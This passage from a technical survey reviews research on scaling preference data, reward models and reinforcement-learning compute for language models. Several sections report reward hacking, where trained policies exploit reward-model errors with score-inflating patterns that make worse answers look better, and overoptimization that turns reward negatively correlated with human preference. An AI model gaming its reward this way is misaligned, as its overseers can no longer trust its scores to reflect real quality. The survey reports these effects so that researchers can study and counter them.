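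The choice of comparisons to add can matter more than their number. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing samples of four public preference datasets, which ranged from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, doubling the sample helped the larger reward models less than the smaller ones. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the largest gains, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling.

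On RewardBench, a standard test that covers chat, reasoning and safety, more data often made no difference to scores and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF. The ranking varied by skill, with SafeRLHF ahead on safety at every sample size and HH-RLHF ahead on reasoning. A developer who adds 100,000 comparisons about one kind of behavior shouldn't expect much improvement in another.

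*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better scores on newer tests. A flat curve on RewardBench is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has stopped improving.

Shen, Sharma and Qin also swapped the labels on 30% of the training pairs. The reward models kept 79 to 95% of their best accuracy, which the paper describes as fairly robust. But guessing already scores 50%, so a reward model whose best accuracy was 65% would be barely better than guessing if it kept 79% of that, or 51%. The models at the upper end of the range were robust, which suggests that developers can tolerate a good deal of careless labeling if the dataset suits the task.

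### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid labels cost too much to collect by the tens of millions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, used votes instead in *WorldPM*. They paired replies to the same question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and treated the reply with more net votes as preferred. This gave 15 million pairs, or about 30 billion tokens. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once.

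An earlier comparison used 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and what models learned from Stack Exchange carried over best to other tests. Even a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). So at least some of what a reward model learns from votes is not specific to the subject.

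Wang and colleagues then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets of three kinds. Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains an error or does not address the question. Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Subjective tests use the preferences of people or GPT-4. The table shows how the loss changed as the training data grew.

| Kind of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
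|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | no improvement on any set | falls weakly on some sets, rises on some harder ones | falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | no downward trend | no downward trend | no downward trend |

Where the loss fell, it followed a power law, as pre-training loss does. Late in the 72B run, after about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. The drop happened in one run, so it is hard to know what it means.

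These results qualify the claim that gains from preference data plateau early. At fifteen million pairs, models were still getting better at spotting errors, and the largest model was also still getting better at recognizing correct answers. On graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's loss rose while the 72B model kept improving with the same data, so the base model set the limit there. A team working only with the 7B model would have concluded that more preference data was useless for those questions.

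The claim holds up best on the subjective tests, which are closest to the usual purpose of preference training. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the flat trend to style. Early in training, the reward model picked the winning reply in 82% of held-out forum pairs where the longer reply had won, but in only 57% where the shorter reply had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the data. The model started with a crude bias toward longer replies, which gradually weakened. Many voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and GPT-4 also rates such answers higher. A reward model that relies less on length can therefore score lower on these tests even as it gets better at judging content.

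To check this, the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting. The 72B model then moved ahead of the 7B model on the human-labeled sets, but more training data still brought no improvement. The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled under strict quality control, and the trend was flat there too. Style therefore explains at most part of the result. Wang and colleagues suspect that other disagreements between forum voters and the people who labeled the tests may explain more of it.

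The point at which more preference data appears to stop helping can depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers from a 7B chat model, then scored the chosen answers on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. On Arena Hard, whose judging instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving until the reward model had been trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, which asks only for the better output, the 72B reward model from the same training run did best after 0.6 million pairs, about one-seventeenth as many.

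Forum votes can also replace some of the expensive labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without first training them on forum votes. The table shows accuracy in percent on Chatbot Arena votes and on pairs of mathematics solutions.

| Preference set | Pairs | Arena votes, without forum stage | Arena votes, with | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with |
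|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

The forum stage plus 7,000 careful labels beat 100,000 pairs without the forum stage, but not 800,000. The forum stage added less as the ordinary set grew, with its gain in mathematics falling from 7.2 points to 3.6. The three sets differ in quality as well as size, so the table can't show exactly how many ordinary pairs the forum stage replaces.

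Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model produces a better policy. They used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, against two reward models that differed only in that one was also trained on 15 million forum comparisons. The extra data raised the policy's score from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 in code, but by only about a point in open-ended question answering.

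They still conclude that further progress on subjective tasks depends more on better ways of collecting preferences than on the amount of data. Fifteen million pairs is a small dataset compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, so their results cannot show where the falling curves would end.

### Comparisons that AI models label

Another way to reduce the cost of labels is to have models do most of the labeling. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels under a strict protocol, using search engines and code execution where needed. Language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs that resembled the ones the current reward model got wrong.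 This stage produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without human help.

The resulting reward models are much better than their predecessors. The company's previous generation used an 80,000-pair dataset, which became the starting point for the new collection. An 8B reward model from that generation averaged 69.1 across seven benchmarks, while a 3B model trained on the new data averages 77.1. Going from 80,000 to 26 million pairs is a little over eight doublings, so the gain is about one point per doubling, close to what Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020 at a far smaller scale. The match may be a coincidence, since the new set is also cleaner and the models differ. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement, based on their tests, to both the size of the set and its careful selection.

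The same two models score 62.2 and 69.1 on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Forum data did not improve scores on this kind of test, but these results show that higher scores were possible. Comparisons that better matched Arena voters' preferences could still raise the score.

Developers can also spend more compute on each judgment. *RRC* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning a number. Taking more votes from a 3B reward model and comparing each answer with more reference answers steadily improved the trained policy's accuracy. The gains shrank as votes or references were added, and 8 or 16 references were enough for a substantial improvement.

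### More prompts and more answers for the policy

The main evidence for an early plateau comes from policy training. Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models to find out which parts of RLHF benefit from extra compute. Most runs started from an SFT version of GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and others used policies of about 32 and 200 billion parameters. The reward model learned from human preferences on chat and from right-or-wrong labels in mathematics and code, so the study covers a mixture of preference data and checked answers.

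Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts to test the effect of using more, and tracked benchmark scores during training. Reward rose throughout, but scores on competition mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then barely changed, so most of the prompts contributed little beyond a higher reward.

They also varied the number of answers the policy writes to each prompt, from 1 to 16, and enlarged the batches in proportion to keep the number of updates the same. The biggest improvements came between one answer and four. The table gives the scores for 4 and 16 answers under PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. MATH tests competition mathematics, GSM8K grade-school mathematics, GPQA graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench programming, and MMLU general knowledge.

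| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

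Quadrupling the number of answers per prompt raised the average score by 0.7 points with the 9B reward model and by 0.1 with the 32B one. Switching to the larger reward model added 1.2 points at four answers per prompt. General knowledge scores ended slightly below the SFT model's in all four runs. GRPO gave similar averages, between 52.0 and 53.9. Differences of a few tenths of a point on such tests could easily be chance, but it is clear enough that RLHF added two or three points and that most of that gain took few resources.

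In the same study, additional data helped more when it went to the reward model. Hou and colleagues used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and found that best-of-$n$ results kept improving as they went from an eighth of the questions to all of them. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions worked better than having more solutions to each. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

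### Why the policy stops improving

Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model, and some of their results support this. Policies trained with the larger reward model did better at reasoning than those trained with the smaller one, but worse on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness. AlignBench performance also dropped when the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt. The researchers think the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human labels.

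Stiennon and colleagues had already found that errors in a reward model can harm the policy trained against it. They optimized summarization policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao and colleagues' later measurements used another model as the judge, so this human result is a useful check on them.

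The plateau that Hou and colleagues found comes at least partly from the training method, not only from reward errors. When they used the same reward models to pick the best of several answers, scores rose much more than when they trained the policy with PPO. The reward models could identify better answers, but PPO did not turn all of that information into a better policy.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found the same plateau with far more prompts. They started with a million training prompts and added five million more in mathematics, programming, creative writing and other areas. Their smaller policy, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on an internal test whether it was trained on the original million or all six million. In the six-million-prompt run, performance peaked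 at around step 3,500 and then declined.

They looked at the rewards to find out why. For most tasks, their reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning problems and the best of several SFT answers for everything else. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the answers, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

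How long the policy kept improving depended on how hard its reward was to fool:

- Where a program checked the answer, test scores rose throughout training.
- Where the reward model compared the answer with a known solution, they rose until about step 2,800.
- Where no known solution existed, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell.

This is good evidence that reward errors cause an earlier plateau. But the experiment is confounded because each kind of reward was used on different tasks, and creative writing might level off sooner than programming under any reward.

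Shen, Liu and colleagues also saw the policy's answers become more alike during training, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer differences to learn from. In their experience, the finished policy was only about as good as picking the best of five answers from the SFT model. By the best-of-$n$ formula in the theory section, that corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats, which is small for so much training.

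They tried two remedies. The first was to add to the original million prompts only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy had earned the lowest rewards. These prompts are harder, and the policy has not yet learned to exploit the reward model on them. The second was to start training on programming, then add mathematics, and later everything else, so that the policy learned from the most reliable rewards first.

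Together the remedies raised the overall score by 1.1 points for both the 25B policy and a larger one of about 150 billion parameters. On a harder version of the test, the 25B policy gained 1.2 points and the 150B policy gained 1.4. Human graders also preferred the new 150B policy, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4. Most of the improvement came from prompt selection, which alone gave the 150B policy 1.1 of its 1.4 points on the harder test.

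When they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, results got worse. The extra prompts were, by design, the ones with higher rewards, where fooling the reward model was more common, so this result doesn't prove that more data does harm in itself. Shen, Liu and colleagues conclude that good training prompts are scarce. Their experiment shows that adding bad ones hurts results, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer could find millions more good ones.

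### Whether larger policies gain less

Hou and colleagues' most worrying result for large developers is that the larger policy gained less from RLHF. With the 32B reward model, RLHF raised the average score on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 4.4 points for the 9B policy, but by only 1.9 points for the 200B policy. If that trend is general, preference training matters less and less as base models improve. Gao and colleagues also found that the larger of their two policies gained less.

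A mismatch in size between the reward model and the policy is not enough to explain this result. A 32B reward model may be unable to score a 200B policy's outputs accurately, and that noise could make the gain shrink. However, Hou and colleagues also ran the comparison with a 200B reward model, and the gain still shrank as the policy grew.

A larger policy also has less room to improve, since it already solves more of the problems. The 9B policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests before RLHF, so a gain of 4.4 points means it fixed about 6.5% of its failures. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share only if it had started at about 71%. That would be a very high score on tests that include GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where the 9B policy scored 28% and 21%. Limited room probably accounts for some of the drop in gain, but not all.

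The training strategy may also be part of the cause. Hou and colleagues used the same strategy at every size to keep the comparison fair, so they didn't tune it for the 200B policy. A strategy that works well at 9 billion parameters can work poorly at 200 billion. The ByteDance remedies helped the larger policy at least as much as the smaller one, so a better strategy can help larger policies too. However, those gains are measured against ordinary RLHF, so they don't show how much RLHF as a whole added at each size.

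Bai and colleagues found the opposite trend two years earlier. They trained models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless, then tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge and language understanding. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the 13B and 52B models got better when the prompt contained no worked examples. They warn that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

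The two studies are less contradictory than they look. When the prompt included worked examples, the large models in Bai and colleagues' tests did about as well after RLHF as before. Preference training probably taught them to show, without examples, abilities that the base model already had. Hou and colleagues started from models that had been through SFT, which teaches much the same thing, so that gain was no longer available. They also measured reasoning on difficult problems, where better behavior alone helps less. Neither study shows how the benefit would change with model size if the starting point and the tests were the same.

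On narrower tasks, preference training can make up for a large difference in model size. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained 1.3B policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7B policy with the same preference training did better still. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this experiment with openly available Pythia models and again found improvements in quality that grew with model size, up to 6.9B. Their 2.8B and 6.9B models beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

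### Fresh comparisons

Most of these plateaus occurred with a fixed reward model, while the policy kept changing. This matters because Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair were already good. Such answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from RLHF once a policy scored high enough.

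To test when the reward becomes unreliable, "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy increasingly higher than the other model did, a sign that the policy was exploiting the training model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

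To address this, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. This added only 22,000 comparisons to the existing 96,000 on helpfulness, but the crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. The paper acknowledges that the crowdworkers themselves may have improved over the same weeks. A controlled comparison with the size of the dataset held fixed also supported the benefit of fresh data.

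Meta trained *Llama 2* in the same way, producing five successive RLHF versions as new batches of comparisons arrived. Its report warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never sees answers from the newest policy. By the last version, GPT-4 rated the model's answers above ChatGPT's more than 60% of the time. Each round needs new human labels, and a developer can't buy them all in advance because the answers to be compared don't exist until the previous round of training ends.

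## Experiments with more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

When a program checks the answers, the policy has no reward model to exploit. Scores in mathematics and programming tend to rise for longer with this training than with RLHF, but on a fixed set of problems they still level off. This suggests that reward errors are not the only cause of the plateau in RLHF.

### The S-shaped curve

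The most detailed measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. The researchers held out another 1,000 problems from the same collection. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of these and recorded the share that were correct. They then fitted this pass rate $R$ as a function of the compute $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

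$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ is the steepness of the rise. Together, $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ determine how quickly the pass rate approaches $A$.

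The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and its curve has a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. The table shows the gain from each doubling of compute on that curve.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain reached | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,727 | 9% | – |
| 5,455 | 24% | 15% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 26% |
| 21,818 | 76% | 26% |
| 43,636 | 91% | 15% |
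| 87,272 | 97% | 6% |

Up to the midpoint, each doubling of GPU-hours raises the pass rate more than the one before. After the midpoint, each doubling adds less than the one before, even though it takes more GPU-hours. The last doubling in the table takes 16 times as many GPU-hours as the first and adds less than half as much, so its gain per GPU-hour is about 40 times lower. If the model had started at a pass rate of 25%, that last doubling would add about 2.3 percentage points.

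Far beyond the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to $C^{-B}$. With $B = 1.70$, ten times the compute leaves 2% of that distance. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' pre-training law, ten times the text leaves about half of the data term. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning levels off sooner than pre-training, though pass rate and loss are different measures. The comparison also assumes that the ceiling is fixed.

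### How well early training predicted late training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, then trained for another 50,000. The new scores followed the prediction closely. Refitting the curve to the whole run raised the estimated ceiling only from 0.645 to 0.655. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the scores out to 45,000 GPU-hours.

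These tests were easier than they sound because, according to the fitted curves, the 8B model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and Scout had made 90% by 16,000. The results show that a curve that has started to flatten will keep flattening as expected. They are much weaker evidence that one can predict the ceiling from the early, steep part of the curve.

### What moves the ceiling

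Khatri and colleagues started with a common recipe and tested changes to it one at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes raised the fitted ceiling a lot, a different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates) and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer. The higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduces a mismatch between the software that writes answers and the software that trains on them, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers or rescale the rewards, mostly affected speed.

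The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested removing each one in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time every version reached about the same ceiling, even without the better loss function or the higher precision. They still kept both because these choices made training more stable or efficient, and the higher precision helped again on Scout.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. Some of the low "ceilings" in the first tests may have been measured on runs that were about to fail. The instability also shows that a policy can get worse without a reward model to exploit.

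Within the stable recipe, the changes in the next table had larger effects on the ceiling. Three repeated runs had ceilings within 0.015 of their typical ceiling, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8B, batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
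| 8B, 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress. At 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard run has made half of its total gain, while the run with longer answers has made about 6% of its own. A team comparing the two at that point would pick the standard run, which has the lower ceiling.

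The larger model, Scout, raised the performance ceiling most. It also overtook the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Even with its best settings, the 8B model remained 6.5 percentage points behind, which fits the claim that the base model limits what post-training can achieve. But this compares only two models, which differ in architecture as well as size.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a plateau as the point where training has reinforced nearly all the success that the base model could produce on the task. It recommends checking the rewards within each group of answers. If all the answers in a group start to get the same reward early in training, the learning signal has collapsed. If rewards still vary within groups but the average has stopped rising, the task is saturated and more tuning will usually waste compute.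 This check is useful, but it can't show that the base model is the limit, because training settings can also affect where a model plateaus. The 8B model in ScaleRL leveled off at 0.610 with one batch size and 0.645 with another.

### Dividing the compute within a run

A developer also has to decide how to use the compute within a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure it as the number of answers the policy writes:

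$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ is the number of answers per problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a budget of 10 million answers pays for about 39,000 updates at 8 answers per problem, or 610 updates at 512.

The team used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such divisions. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of two sets of mathematics problems. The model initially solved each problem in the easy set in 30 to 60% of its attempts, and each problem in the hard set in at most about 6%.

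The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then leveled off. With fewer answers per problem, performance improved quickly at first but soon flattened, while with more it kept improving for longer. With 32 problems per update, 512 answers per problem worked best on the easy set at the largest budgets, and increasing that to 2,048 brought no further gain.

On the hard set, the best $n$ leveled off at a lower value, which is surprising because rare successes would seem to call for more attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that a large $n$ uses much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve. A smaller $n$ allows more updates on problems it has started to solve.

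The effect of extra answers also depends on how hard the problem is. On easy problems, a large $n$ mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems on which all four test answers were right. On hard problems, it mainly raised the share on which at least one of the four was right.

Hardware often fixes the total number of answers per update, which is the number of problems, $B_p$, times the number of answers per problem, $n$. With that total fixed, on the easy set it was best to use more problems when there was time for only a few updates, and more answers per problem when there was time for many. The hard set showed no such steady pattern. Varying $n$ changed the validation score more than varying $B_p$ did, by 9.2% compared with 1.9% on the easy set and 3.1% compared with 2.2% on the hard set. The team therefore recommends choosing $n$ to suit the budget, using the fewest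 problems per update that keep training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into more updates.

Khatri and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem, and Hou and colleagues gained little by going from 4 to 16. Those ranges are narrow compared with the one in *IsoCompute Playbook*, and larger numbers of answers help mainly in long runs.

When training on a single problem, more updates should in theory work better than more answers per update. But real training covers many problems at once, and an update that helps with one can hurt another, which Cheng, Xie and colleagues call interference. At equal compute, training with 8 answers per problem left more problems almost unsolved than training with 128. This happened even on the easy set, where the model could already solve each problem some of the time. Interference can therefore hold scores down even when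 the rewards are correct and the base model's coverage is good.

The general pattern also held for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, but the best number of answers per problem differed. On easy problems, validation scores for both models leveled off or fell at 128 answers per problem. The best number also depended on the size of the problem set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept benefiting up to 512 answers per problem with 6,000 problems, but only up to 256 with 500 problems, where 512 led to overfitting.

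Problem difficulty also affects which training settings are stable. A KL penalty combined with a bonus for varied output helped on the easy set but destabilized training on the hard one. Training only on problems the model had failed 128 times out of 128 made the model forget how to solve easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones largely prevented this. A developer can copy the procedure from *IsoCompute Playbook*, but would need to find the best numbers again for each model and problem set.

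### Why short runs cannot reveal the ceiling

Near its midpoint, the S-curve is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Its slope there is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = \frac{(A - R_0)\,B}{4}.$$

A curve with a total gain of 40 points and a steepness of 2 has the same slope as one with a total gain of 80 points and a steepness of 1. The two separate clearly only when one begins to bend, which happens after a short run has ended.

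Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models to solve chess puzzles. Only their 20-million-parameter models reached the bend in the curve. The larger models would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run, so the team fitted straight lines to their results instead. Among the ten 20-million-parameter runs, the estimated ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for models with a lower pre-training loss.

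In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an S-curve or a straight line better predicted how Qwen3-14B-Base would improve with more reinforcement learning. They trained the model once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. For the mathematics run's scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the S-curve explained 98.1% of the early variance and the line explained 98.2%. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened on several tests as the S-curve predicted. The researchers could not have predicted this difference from how well the curves fitted the first 200 steps.

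The fitted ceilings were also unreliable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. For the mathematics run on the same test, the fitted ceiling was 100% and the midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the length of the run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

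The choice of formula can matter even in a long run. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, the usual form for pre-training, on the 8B model's 100,000-GPU-hour run. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000. The S-curve gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the second half of the run supported that estimate. For runs too unstable to fit, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the highest observed score as the ceiling, so a published "ceiling" may not be an extrapolation.

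Whether performance has a ceiling can depend on the unit used to measure it. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents that are not language models to play the video games Starpilot and Craftax. Because the average game score was hard to extrapolate, they compared each pair of agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the win rates to Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo rose by 224 to 241 points with each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would then beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time. Elo has no upper limit, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so steady progress in Elo can look like a plateau in pass rate. Even so, the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment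 has a scaling law.

### New problems and new environments

The ceiling on a policy's performance depends on the problems it is trained on. With methods like GRPO, only problems that the policy solves some of the time produce updates, so a fixed set gradually runs out of useful problems and improvement slows. Adding problems that the improved policy solves only sometimes would restore the training signal. A model that has leveled off on competition mathematics may therefore still have much to gain from training on longer proofs or software projects.

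Progress on the training distribution doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection was still rising.

The two runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues show how much the mix of problems can matter. After 200 steps, the model trained only on mathematics scored 33.1% on AIME 2024, and the one that also trained on programming scored 46.2%. Adding programming also raised the fitted ceiling from 36% to 47%. But Khatri and colleagues found no such benefit from combining mathematics and code. Their ceiling for mathematics was 0.595 with both subjects and 0.610 with mathematics alone, a difference within the margin of error. Broader training can also do harm. On a test of tool use, the model trained on both subjects scored 30.9% before training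 and 20.6% after.

In 2026, several groups tried increasing the number of training environments. An environment consists of tasks and the rules for what the model can do and how it is scored. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" is used to mean three things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. The S-curve describes the first. The third matters most for the wider question, because agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change.

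*EnvFactory* (2026) tests this with software environments that require a model to use tools over several steps. It trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or 85 environments, using SFT followed by reinforcement learning. More environments improved multi-step tool use on a separate benchmark at all three model sizes. The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally. Because SFT also used the larger sets of environments, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

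*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares variety with quantity more directly. It reports training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. In one environment the model had to work out a program's output, and in another, a possible input. The smaller synthetic set gave a higher pass@10 on programming and better results on mathematics, which was in neither set. This shows that a model can gain more from different kinds of problems than from a larger number of the same kind. The two sets also differ in origin, though, so the number of environments may not be the whole explanation.

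## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with a checker raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the base model could already produce the correct answers, and training only makes it produce them more often. Others think training can create abilities the base model lacked. If the first group is right, the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve, however much compute a developer uses.

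The usual test compares pass@k before and after training at a large $k$, such as 256 or 1,024. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if pass@k at large $k$ stays near or below the base model's, training has mainly shifted probability among answers that the base model could already give. If the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved with the same number of samples, training has raised the limit on what the model can solve.

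### How pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@64 is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or 73%. Reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to about 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 samples per problem.

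Training can raise pass@k without giving the model a new ability. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 2%, pass@64 rises from 6% to 73%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Average pass@k can also fall when the model has learned to solve a new problem, if it has lost the ability to solve several others.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Pass@k depends mostly on problems with a success rate of around $1/k$ or less, so training can raise or lower it just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has.

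### Evidence that training only selects

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with up to 1,024 answers sampled per problem. The trained models scored higher when few answers were sampled, but the base models caught up and overtook them when the number of answers per problem reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than the trained model with 128 answers per problem.

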